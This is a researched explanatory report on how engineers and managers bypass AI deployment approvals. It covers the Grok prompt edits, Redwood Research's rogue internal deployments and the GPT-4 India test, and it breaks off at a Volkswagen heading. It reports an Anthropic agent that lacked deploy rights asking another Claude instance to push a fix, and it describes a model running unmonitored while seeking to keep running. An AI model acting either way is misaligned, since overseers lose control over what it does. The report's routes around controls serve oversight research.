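# Engineers who bypass approval: how likely they are to cause unsafe AI deployment, and what prevents it

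## How an AI change reaches users, and what it means to bypass approval

Companies that offer AI systems constantly retrain the model, reword its instructions, adjust the filters that screen its answers and connect it to new tools. An approval process is the set of reviews and sign-offs that such a change must pass before it goes live. Someone bypasses approval when they put a change into use without the required sign-offs, whatever their motive. If one engineer can do that, their bad judgement can affect every user of a product. It can also give an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools instead of only answering) powers that nobody agreed to give it.

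How likely an engineer is to cause an unsafe deployment by bypassing approval depends a good deal on routine details such as where a company stores its prompts, who can edit a setting, and what the release software checks before it starts a program. The risk can therefore differ greatly between two companies with the same written rule.

### From an engineer's machine to production

Suppose an engineer at a chatbot company thinks the product refuses too many medical questions and wants to soften one line of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. If the company keeps its prompts with its code, the engineer edits a private copy and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edit into the shared version. A bigger project would start with a design review, though that review no longer always involves a second person. Clinton explains in *How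 Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that teams at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, may approve their own project if Claude rates the launch as low-risk.

Next a colleague reads the edit and approves it or objects. This step is based on separation of duties, which *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines as the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. For example, the person who authorises a paycheck should not also prepare it. In software, the principle usually means that the author of a change may not approve it. One way to enforce this is two-person approval, where an action does not proceed until a second authorised person agrees. Google applied this rule to most of its source code as of May 2024, according to *Binary Authorization for Borg*, the company's description of its internal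 controls.

Automated checks run around the same time. They matter most for small edits, which people approve with little scrutiny. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine and would normally have got a quick approval. The company's automated reviewer flagged that the change would have broken the service's login checks.

After the merge, a build system turns the code into a runnable program. At Google, this happens in a locked-down environment isolated from the employees who requested the build, and the system signs a certificate listing exactly what went into the program. When someone tries to start the program, the software that runs Google's data centres checks the certificate against the policy for that service. If the check fails, the software blocks the program, even if the person is authorised to deploy it.

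A careful company then releases the change in stages. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, sends new software to its own employees first and then to growing shares of customers, and automatically rolls it back if something looks wrong. Configuration changes did not go through these stages. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that a configuration change reached 90% of the company's servers within seconds, and that two such changes caused global outages in November and December 2025. Nobody had bypassed a release gate, because the normal process for configuration changes had none. By spring 2026 Cloudflare had moved most internal configuration changes to staged release, and Google already required the same review for configuration supplied at deployment as for code.

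For the engineer with the medical prompt, this last step matters most. If the prompt is stored in the code repository, a colleague has to see the edit, but if it's in a settings panel that the whole team can edit live, the only obstacle may be a rule in the staff handbook.

A company can enforce approval by machinery, so that an unapproved change does not run, or by policy, so that someone will object afterwards if anyone notices. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes the difference at Bashi AI, a London start-up with three people in its engineering team. GitHub, the service that hosts the company's code, has a setting that blocks a merge until a second account has approved it and the tests have passed. In the five working days before the company left this setting on for everybody, administrators could switch enforcement off, and 17 merges went into the main or production version without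 prior approval. For one of them, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged the change, and put the number back ten seconds later. After the change, all 263 merges into the main version over two weeks met both conditions, leaving aside routine updates by a software bot.

Written rules did worse. Cloudflare describes rules without enforcement as "suggestions". Of 45 standing corrections that Bashi AI had recorded for its coding agents, 35 existed only as text and 3 were fully enforced by a mechanism.

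Even good release controls can be turned off, so their effectiveness depends heavily on who has standing access. Standing access is a permanent right to reach a system, rather than one granted for a single task and then withdrawn. An engineer with standing administrator access to the release settings can suspend the rule that is supposed to bind them.

### What one person can change

Six kinds of change can make an AI system unsafe, and they require very different amounts of staff and computing. Companies seldom publish these figures for individual changes, so the estimates below are rough.

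| Change | What it alters | People it normally takes | Computing it normally takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier model weights | The numbers a model learns in training, and so everything it can do | Hundreds, across data, training, testing and infrastructure | Thousands of AI chips or more, for weeks or months |
| Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) | Its habits, tone and refusals, sometimes its skills | One to a handful for a narrow job; a team for a main product | From one chip for some hours to a large cluster |
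| System prompt | The instructions the model receives before each conversation | One | Almost none |
| Safety filter settings | Which requests or answers the screening software blocks | One to move a threshold; a small team to train a new filter | Almost none, unless the filter needs retraining |
| Tool access | Which outside systems the model can reach, such as email or a database | One to connect an existing tool; a few to build one | Almost none |
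| Agent permissions | What an agent may do without asking, such as run commands or merge code | One, with the right access | Almost none |

No engineer is going to train a frontier model alone and in secret, because the job would tie up a large part of the company's chips and colleagues would notice. Even a routine update to an existing model is a group effort. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how staff usually test many small training adjustments separately, combine them into one model, run evaluations and expert trials, and then try the result on a small number of users. Changing a system prompt is much easier, as the same account shows. In April 2025 OpenAI found that its latest version of GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Staff reduced the damage by editing the system prompt late on a Sunday night.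 They began withdrawing that version on Monday, and the withdrawal took around 24 hours.

Even a light change can make a model worse. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its coding product that told the model to keep its answers short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the instruction passed weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests, run after users complained, showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after release. It had gone through normal testing, and it harmed coding quality, not safety. But an instruction like this could presumably also make a model worse at refusing harmful requests, and an engineer who bypassed the approval process would also skip the testing.

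Although training a model takes hundreds of people, one person may be able to switch on a model that already exists, which qualifies the table's top row. Once the weights are on a company's servers, connecting an internal service to them can take only a configuration change. This matters mainly for internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Such a system may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public version, and may face fewer checks before deployment. Google's controls, for example, allowed development jobs without access to sensitive data to run with fewer checks. For the iterative development of machine-learning code, the company used substitute controls instead of human review before deployment. It was unclear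 in 2025 how much scrutiny AI companies in general gave to internal use, and Stix and colleagues knew of no public evidence either way.

So an engineer acting alone could realistically change prompts, filters, tools and permissions, or run small fine-tuning jobs. At a company with loose internal controls, they could also switch on someone else's model.

### Four kinds of bypass

People skip approval for quite different reasons.

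In the most innocent kind of bypass, an engineer sees a problem, believes the fix is good, and ships it without asking. xAI gave this explanation for an edit to the prompt of its chatbot Grok in February 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes a company co-founder's statement that an employee had made a change "that they thought would help".

A routine workaround is a habit, usually shared by a team. Suppose a team finds that review takes three days but changes filed as configuration do not need it, so the team starts filing other changes as configuration. After a month, nobody on the team thinks of this as breaking a rule. Most of these changes will be harmless, but a harmful one can also skip review this way. A routine workaround is different from a company's deliberate choice to drop review. Vercel, a web-hosting company, lets 58% of the changes in its largest code repository merge with no human reviewer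 because it decided that low-risk changes do not need one. An engineer who follows that policy is not bypassing approval.

Engineers can also bypass approval by misusing an emergency exception. Most serious operations have some form of break-glass access, an emergency route around normal approval that the company permits, logs and reviews afterwards. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* provides for such an override in cases like a threat to human life or to an organisation's critical work. Misuse means taking this route to meet a deadline, or never bringing the change back for review. Misuse can be hard to distinguish from legitimate use. Of the 17 unapproved merges at Bashi AI, 16 came under a recorded emergency change during a security repair. Thirteen of the 17 were approved afterwards and 4 never were, and Manji expects an auditor to treat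 those two outcomes very differently. Companies also cannot simply make the emergency route as narrow as possible, because staff may need it during an outage. During its 2025 outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, and the company has since built backup access for 18 key services.

The remaining kind is deliberate sabotage or misuse, where the engineer knows the company would forbid the change but wants the result anyway. The engineer might want to slant a chatbot's answers, plant a hidden weakness or take data. Security staff use the term "insider risk" for the risk from anyone with legitimate access, and Google's definition also includes outsiders who have stolen an employee's credentials.

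Release controls work the same way whatever the engineer's motive. Google built its deployment check to limit what one person can do alone, whether that person is malicious, mistaken or the victim of a stolen account. Motive matters more for estimating how often bypasses will happen and for choosing softer remedies, such as faster review, which may win over an engineer who takes a shortcut to be helpful but won't stop a saboteur. Outsiders often cannot tell what the motive was. After Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in May 2025, xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompts, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). That statement establishes that a bypass happened, but not why.

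Two other things look like these bypasses and need separate treatment. One is an override by executives. A chief executive who orders a launch over the safety team's objections often has authority over the process itself, and so can waive it where an engineer can only evade it. (Plenty of bad launches involve neither. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the flattering GPT-4o was slightly off; the company weighed their doubts against good test results and released it. It made the wrong call, as it later said, but it made the call through its own procedure.)

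The other is an AI agent acting on its own. At Anthropic, an agent that investigated faults had no permission to deploy repairs. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude instance that could write code and asked it to push the fix. Clinton reports that a human review gate caught the attempt. No engineer had decided to bypass approval. But if an engineer tells an agent to merge an unapproved change, the engineer is bypassing approval.

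Three older terms from research on organisations overlap with the subject. Shadow IT is technology that staff use for work without the organisation's approval. People now call it shadow AI when the technology is an AI tool, such as a private chatbot account. A skunkworks is a small team that management has exempted from normal procedures. Its work is not a bypass unless its product goes live without an approval that the exemption doesn't cover. Bootlegging is research or development that employees do without management's permission, often hoping to present it once it works. A bootlegged prototype becomes a bypass when someone connects it to production, the live systems that users, customers or staff depend on.

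### Where opinions divide

One view is that a lone engineer is a real danger, because the changes one person can make alone can alter a model's behaviour overnight. In a company with thousands of employees, only one of them needs to have a bad idea and the right access.

Others argue that engineers mostly follow the approval process and that managers are the ones who bypass it, because they have launch dates to meet and the authority to grant themselves exceptions.

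Others blame the process. They argue that if approval takes days for a trivial edit, competent people will find a way round it, and the company has in effect trained them to do so. Vercel makes a similar argument as part of its case for dropping human review of low-risk changes, saying that compulsory approval of every small styling edit slows engineers down without making the code safer.

The newest view is that approval has become a formality because engineers hand their authority to AI agents. By July 2026, an agent was landing 65% of the product engineering changes made by Anthropic's Claude Code team, according to notes in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Where agents also submit approvals through people's accounts, as some did at Bashi AI, the record may show a second person's approval when no second person gave it.

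These views can all be partly true, and much of the disagreement is about facts. It is disputed whether unapproved changes reach production through one person acting alone or because someone senior allows them, whether faster approval makes bypasses rarer, and whether a recorded approval shows that a human decided anything. It is also disputed how much harm comes from changes that bypass approval, compared with bad changes that pass every review. The answers affect what a company should buy or build. For example, two-person approval stops an engineer from acting alone, but it is a weak defence against a manager to whom both people report, and no defence if AI agents are operating both accounts.

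## The view that one engineer is enough

The argument that a lone engineer is a serious danger rests partly on how many people have access. Suppose 200 people at a company can edit a live system prompt, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of making a reckless edit. The chance of at least one reckless edit that year is about 18%. If only ten people have access, it is about 1%. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why people who hold this view worry more about access than about character. Hiring and training can make each person less likely to act recklessly, but if enough people have access, one of them will eventually make a reckless edit.

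They can also point to two incidents in 2025 involving Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company xAI runs on the social network X. Both times, xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without permission.

### Two edits to Grok's prompt

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and the model soon embarrassed its owner. It told users that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty, and it named Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation. The company patched the death penalty answers. Then, around 23 February, users who had switched on a display of the model's reasoning found a new instruction in it. Grok was to ignore any source saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation.

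Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed on X that Sunday that an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Reason (2025) collects other posts in which he said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes Babuschkin as saying that Musk was not involved and that the system was working as it should, since xAI kept its prompts open.

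That verdict is generous, because users found the instruction only after it had gone live, doing the review a colleague should have done beforehand. The prompt was also less open than Babuschkin implied. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) notes that it contained a line telling Grok never to display the prompt. Babuschkin said the line was meant to stop the prompt from appearing in answers by accident.

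Less than three months later it happened again, and far more people noticed. According to xAI, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, someone modified the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. For several hours that day, whatever people asked, the bot kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim about violence against white farmers. It did this to a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got a paragraph about farm attacks. The broadcaster CNBC reproduced the behaviour, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. By Thursday the replies had stopped, and someone had deleted many of them.

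xAI ignored reporters for more than a day and posted an explanation late on Thursday. VentureBeat reprints it. The edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy, and the existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". The statement gave the time of the edit but not the time of its reversal, and it did not name anyone or explain how they had got round the review. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and it would set up a team to respond to bad answers around the clock.

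Taken at face value, the two incidents strongly support the view that one engineer is enough. Neither edit required much skill or computing power, and the second got through at a company that had already been in the news for the first. Both were also clumsy. Golbeck told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2025), that someone seemed to have hard-coded the answer and made a mistake, so that it came up much more often than they intended. If the second edit had affected only questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer, so the known cases may be only the badly executed ones. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* predicts that later interventions of this sort will be subtler.

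### Doubts about xAI's account

The February incident at xAI may have been a failed review rather than a bypass. According to The Decoder, xAI's review process reportedly missed the change before a larger update went live, so a reviewer may have had the line in front of them and let it through. Both could be true, for example if the employee added the line to a larger update without mentioning it. Babuschkin's quoted posts don't make clear what happened.

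In May, people disagreed about who was responsible. Gizmodo noted that xAI's wording strongly suggested an insider but did not plainly say that an employee had done it. Some suspected Musk, who was born in South Africa and was making similar claims that week. The Trump administration had just admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* reports that sceptics asked why one company had so many rogue employees. The investor Paul Graham thought the behaviour looked like a bug from a recent patch, which would mean an ordinary release had gone wrong.

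The technical evidence is consistent with an edit to Grok's prompt. Golbeck argued that chatbot answers normally vary, but Grok's kept making nearly identical points. Talking Points Memo's *Grok’s ‘White Genocide’ Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized* reports that independent researchers got similar replies by putting a short instruction before the user's question. Grok also produced what it presented as the text of the instruction, though Platformer warns that chatbots invent such things. But an edit ordered by an executive would have produced the same replies, so this evidence doesn't show whether whoever made the edit had permission.

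xAI's word is the only evidence on that point. It deserves some weight, because it is embarrassing for a company to admit that someone can bypass its review process, especially when this has happened before. But that admission would be less embarrassing than saying that the owner had asked for the edit. Babuschkin's denial that Musk was involved covered only the February incident. Musk also works on Grok's prompt himself. In a July 2025 post, which Maginative (2025) reproduces, he described spending several hours trying to fix the chatbot's politics that way.

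The February incident was probably a real case of a well-meaning engineer acting alone. The May statement is good evidence that someone could bypass xAI's review, but that person may have been either a junior engineer or someone no colleague would have dared to stop. If it was someone colleagues wouldn't have dared to stop, the incident should be counted as a management override.

### The July failure, which xAI did not blame on an employee

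At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that the Grok bot on X depended on. The next day the bot posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports the company's explanation, which mentions no unauthorised change. According to xAI, the update unexpectedly brought obsolete instructions back into use, and staff ran experiments to find which lines caused the behaviour. They identified an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another to reflect the tone of the post being answered, which led Grok to give extremist replies to extremist posts.

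Some observers doubted this explanation too. The Prindle Institute notes that Musk had complained about Grok in June and promised an upgrade, and that xAI posted new lines to its public prompt on 5 July. Willison at first suspected one of the published lines, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame a prompt at all, since small changes to instructions do not push other companies' models into Nazism. He thought the underlying fault was xAI's loose approach to making the model safe, which the prompt merely exposed.

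The July failure was arguably the worst of the three, and by xAI's own account it did not involve a bypass. It also exposes a gap in the remedy xAI had promised in May. Requiring review of every prompt edit does little if a change elsewhere in the code can pull old text into the prompt. Testing the bot's answers before release would have had a better chance of catching both the May and July failures. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that if a prompt did cause the May incident, xAI had gone to production without sufficient testing. Such testing works whether the author of the change is careless, malicious or following orders, as long as the release software runs it automatically and the author cannot switch it off.

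Grok's most expensive known problem involved nonconsensual explicit images that it had generated, including content involving minors. In May 2026 SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, disclosed lawsuits and investigations over the images. According to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), the company had set aside more than $500 million for potential litigation losses. In its filing, SpaceX connected these harms with Grok's "Spicy" modes, which were product features, so this problem did not come from a secret edit either.

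### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI began publishing its prompts immediately. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that the company was regularly releasing the full text for several Grok products, including the bot on X. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published nothing comparable for their leading systems, so for a while xAI was well ahead of most competitors.

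The public copy was not reliable, though. Staff updated it by hand, and Willison found that it had never included the line about offending politically correct people, which xAI blamed for the July failure. Someone who read every published change would have had no warning. Willison suggested automatically publishing each new prompt to the public repository when it went live.

In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the prompt repository had last changed on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated other repositories in September. The prompts themselves had probably changed since November, because by April 2026 a collection of leaked prompts, *System Prompts Leaks*, listed one for a newer model, Grok 4.2. Also in April, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the system prompts of its chat products. xAI seems to have kept its promise to publish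 its prompts for about six months, with at least one important omission, and then stopped.

Publishing Grok's prompts in full would still have revealed only one way of steering a chatbot. In April 2025 Grok was giving much softer answers about Musk and misinformation than it had in February, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have used other methods, such as further training. When someone asked for openness about those methods too, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

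xAI's promise of mandatory review is much harder to check from outside. xAI did not blame a rogue employee for the July failure, but that is equally consistent with the review process having started to work and with nobody having tried to bypass it in those eight weeks.

There is a little more evidence from July about the monitoring team, which xAI said in May was meant to respond faster when every other measure had failed. xAI said that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once. If the update was live for 16 hours, the bot kept running until about three in the afternoon. So somebody was watching, but the company took at least three hours to turn off a chatbot that was praising Hitler.

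### An older case, from self-driving cars

Engineers could override software limits long before chatbots. The best-known example involves Anthony Levandowski, who led hardware development in Google's early self-driving car project. According to an October 2018 New Yorker article by Charles Duhigg, quoted in Salon (2018), an executive named Isaac Taylor learned in 2011 that Levandowski had modified the cars' software while Taylor was on paternity leave. The change let Levandowski take the cars on routes that were otherwise forbidden.

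Levandowski and Taylor then went for a drive, with Levandowski behind the wheel as the safety driver. Jalopnik's *The Engineer In The Google Vs. Uber 'Stolen Tech' Case* describes an alleged crash, on one of the barred routes, that severely injured a Google executive. If the story is accurate, it is closer to what people fear from a lone engineer than anything that happened at xAI, because someone with access removed a technical limit and a person was badly hurt.

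However, the evidence is thin, so the story is best treated as a serious allegation. The New Yorker relied on an anonymous source for its account of the drive, according to Slashdot's *Former Top Waymo Engineer Altered Code To Go on 'Forbidden Routes'*, and the later articles repeat that account without independently confirming it.

Levandowski was also a senior figure on the project, which may explain why he could change the routes in the first place. He told The New Yorker that people whose job is to advance technology cannot make safety their "No. 1 concern", a remark that The Truth About Cars' *Freeway Spinouts and Injuries* (2018) reprints. Someone who believes this may see removing a safeguard as part of the job, and so could do it without being lazy or malicious.

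### Unauthorised use inside an AI company

Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* sets out the most alarming version of the lone-engineer view, which concerns what staff might do with a powerful model that the public never sees. Redwood, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, calls a deployment "rogue" if it runs without the safety measures that the AI company applies to every other use of the model. One such measure is to have a weaker but more trusted model read everything that the stronger one does. Hackers, the model itself or an employee could start a rogue deployment. Redwood imagines employees who want personal gain or have fanatical aims, and senior leaders caught up in a power struggle. It also mentions employees who skip a safety step out of laziness or incompetence.

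The argument depends on the claim that starting a rogue deployment is much easier than causing a catastrophe while safeguards are in place. Redwood assumes a model that could cause a catastrophe if it ran without safeguards, but that is not wildly more intelligent than people. Such a model would need to take a great many actions to cause a catastrophe, and the safeguards could catch it at any of them. Someone who already has direct access to the model's weights might start a rogue deployment with twenty lines of simple Python. Even a small one, running on ten chips for an hour, could let the model take thousands of unmonitored steps while it looked for a way to keep running longer.

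A lazy employee could therefore be nearly as dangerous as a malicious one if the model itself has harmful aims. The employee would only have to leave the monitoring off for the model to act on those aims.

Redwood suspects that rogue use inside the company may be harder to prevent than theft of the weights. A company can limit how much data leaves its data centre, which makes theft easier to detect, but an unauthorised run on its own machines doesn't have to send the weights anywhere. However, the company knows where those machines are and can shut them down, at some expense.

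The public cases support the first half of this argument fairly well, since people with access do sometimes make changes without asking. The February edit is a plausible example of the mundane kind, in which an employee thinks they are helping. There is very little evidence for the severe half. The Grok edits changed what a chatbot said on a social network. Neither is known to have involved direct access to the weights, which fewer people are likely to have than access to a prompt. No motive has been established for the May edit, so it cannot count as a case of malice, and if the sceptics are right about Musk, it illustrates Redwood's worry about senior leaders instead. The Levandowski story shows that overriding a limit can lead to physical injury, but an injury on one drive is far less severe than a catastrophe.

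The lack of severe public cases is only weakly reassuring, because cases inside a company could stay hidden. Users were able to expose both Grok edits because they saw the chatbot's replies. An unauthorised internal run has no users to notice it, and if colleagues discovered one, the company might well deal with it quietly.

Redwood itself is unsure how big the problem is, and thinks it depends on how staff and AI agents need to access the model for their work. It considers the problem probably serious if they do a lot of research with direct access to the weights. If most of them can work through an interface that the company monitors, far fewer people could start a rogue deployment.

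## The view that managers do most of the bypassing

People who hold this view think that managers initiate the most consequential bypasses and that engineers mostly carry them out. An engineer can edit a prompt alone, but releasing a new model to thousands of people requires servers, a product to put it in, and colleagues in several teams who believe that someone has agreed to the release. Managers can arrange all of this. They can also get around an approval process in ways that engineers can't, by declaring that it doesn't apply this time or by telling everyone that it has finished when it hasn't.

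They add that companies have a reason to hide this. A company usually investigates its own failures, and the managers in charge may have something to lose. If they blame a rogue engineer, the company can dismiss or retrain that person without asking who wanted the change or who noticed it and kept quiet. Those who suspected Elon Musk of ordering the May 2025 edit to Grok made this argument.

The best evidence from an AI company that managers do most of the bypassing concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In that case, a large company and a chief executive were accused of getting round a safety board.

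### The safety board and the test in India

Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, which developed its models on Microsoft's computers. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft described the board to the British government in October 2023. The companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before its later use in a product. Staff wrote up how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks, and the board's review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft also ran a separate safety review of each finished product (Microsoft, 2023).

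In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its search engine, Bing, in India, without the board's clearance. The users did not know which model they were talking to. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice. The article summarises Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which made the test widely known again when The New Yorker published it in April 2026. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that the investigation drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including the co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

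OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident, when an employee mentioned it to one of them, Tasha McCauley, after a board meeting. Altman had attended the meeting but had not mentioned the test. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* gives the same sequence, based on an earlier Wall Street Journal account. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, told The New Yorker that the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

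It is less clear what Altman knew at the time. Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft did not disclose the test to OpenAI's leadership. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test, unless the advice came from staff below the leadership, or the leaders knew of the plan but not that Microsoft had carried it out. If Altman knew, he withheld information his directors needed. It would reflect worse on the safety board if he didn't know, because a partner could then ignore the board without the chief executive noticing.

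Microsoft changed its account of which models it had tested in India. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had been testing a chat feature there since late 2020, "based on earlier models". Its spokesman Frank Shaw later told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft then confirmed that they had. If the denial was an honest mistake, Microsoft's press office could not reliably find out which model the company had given the public.

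There is little sign that the test hurt anyone. In November 2022 a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the exchange was genuine, though Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Microsoft had also tested older models in India, so the rude replies may have come from one of those rather than GPT-4.

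Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for more advanced AI, testified about the Indian test in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports that she gave it as an example of OpenAI's shift from research to products. She did not think the model itself posed a major risk, according to CryptoRank, but the precedent bothered her because she wanted safety processes that "we know are being followed reliably".

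The test in India is a clearer bypass than most overrides by executives, because the Deployment Safety Board belonged to both companies and a Microsoft executive presumably could not waive its review alone. The board also seems to have had no technical means of stopping Microsoft from running GPT-4 without approval.

But it is unclear who at Microsoft approved the test. Showing an unreleased model to Bing users in another country sounds like a decision for management, and if the right people received OpenAI's advice against it, the bypass would have been deliberate. Or a product team may have thought a limited trial did not count as a deployment and never asked for approval. Big companies often run small experiments on their users, and the people who run them may not think of them as releases.

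### What Altman said about approvals

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. The other two enhancements didn't necessarily reach users without approval, and Altman may have misunderstood where the reviews stood. The error still mattered, because directors who hear that a review is complete have no reason to ask about it again.

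The second dispute is about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, and the evidence is better. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, gave a video deposition that the court heard in May 2026. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when lawyers asked Murati whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her as saying that what Kwon and Altman said "were not the same thing". Windows Central describes a screenshot, apparently from Murati's work messages, in which Altman made the claim about GPT-4 Turbo.

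A sworn statement, a message from the time and a contradiction from the company's top lawyer make it fairly likely that Altman said this and that it was wrong. It is harder to establish whether he knew it was wrong. Murati now runs a competing AI company, but she doesn't seem to have simply wanted him removed. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports that in 2023 she wanted him to stay as chief executive.

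Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. The testimony about Altman's claim does not prove that, because Murati caught the discrepancy and was senior enough to insist on a review. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo described his version of events to an expert on nonprofit organisations, who said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The expert was assuming that Molo's version was true, so the opinion is not evidence of what happened.

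Altman disagreed under oath with the witnesses who had described him as dishonest, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. After the New Yorker article, he had published a blog post admitting mistakes, including avoiding conflict during the 2023 dispute with his board, according to AI Directory. OpenAI dismissed Musk's lawsuit as sour grapes from a competitor, and the jury rejected it, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. But Musk had sued over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't show who was right about the safety approvals.

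OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. OpenAI then commissioned an independent investigation, but it produced no written report, according to Tech Brew.

Some other complaints about OpenAI's management are weaker evidence of bypassing. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*), but this was a bypass only if the launch needed the board's approval. In September 2026, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that staff had expressed worry in emails about poor monitoring of the newest models during testing. The employees wanted more control over the models and, according to the article, the company ignored them. This fits the argument that recklessness comes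 from above, but the dispute was about how much monitoring was enough, and it could have arisen without anyone skipping an approval.

### Google's "rogue engineer"

The scapegoat argument is easier to test outside generative AI, because investigators there have sometimes obtained internal documents. In May 2010 Google admitted that the cars photographing streets for Street View had also recorded data sent over unprotected Wi-Fi networks. It said that one engineer had written the code for an experimental project, and that Street View's leaders had not wanted the data.

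The US Federal Communications Commission investigated and reported in April 2012 that the cars had picked up the contents of emails, passwords and other private information. Part of the company's story was accurate. One engineer, whom the commission called Engineer Doe, had written the code, and nobody seems to have ordered him to collect people's private messages.

But he had told others at the company what he was doing. His 2006 design document explained that the cars would record users' traffic. It listed discussing privacy with a company lawyer as a to-do item, but that discussion never took place. He sent the document to the project's leaders, who passed it on to the Street View team. He also told at least two colleagues directly, including a senior manager, that the cars were collecting this data.

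The managers told the commission that they had not read the document. One said he had approved it before it was written. Another engineer had checked the code line by line for bugs, and said he had not noticed that it recorded the contents of messages.

Street View's data collection was therefore neither one engineer's secret project nor something management ordered. Google required some review, but the reviewers did not do it. Calling the engineer rogue blamed the only person who had written down the privacy problem and ignored the reviewers who were supposed to read what he wrote. He was also at fault, since he chose to collect the data and didn't follow up with the lawyer. But requiring a second person's approval would not have helped if that person approved documents without reading them.

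The commission could not settle everything either, because the engineer declined to testify, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. It took no action over the data collection, partly because the law was unclear, but proposed fining Google $25,000 for impeding its investigation.

### Volkswagen's "couple of software engineers"

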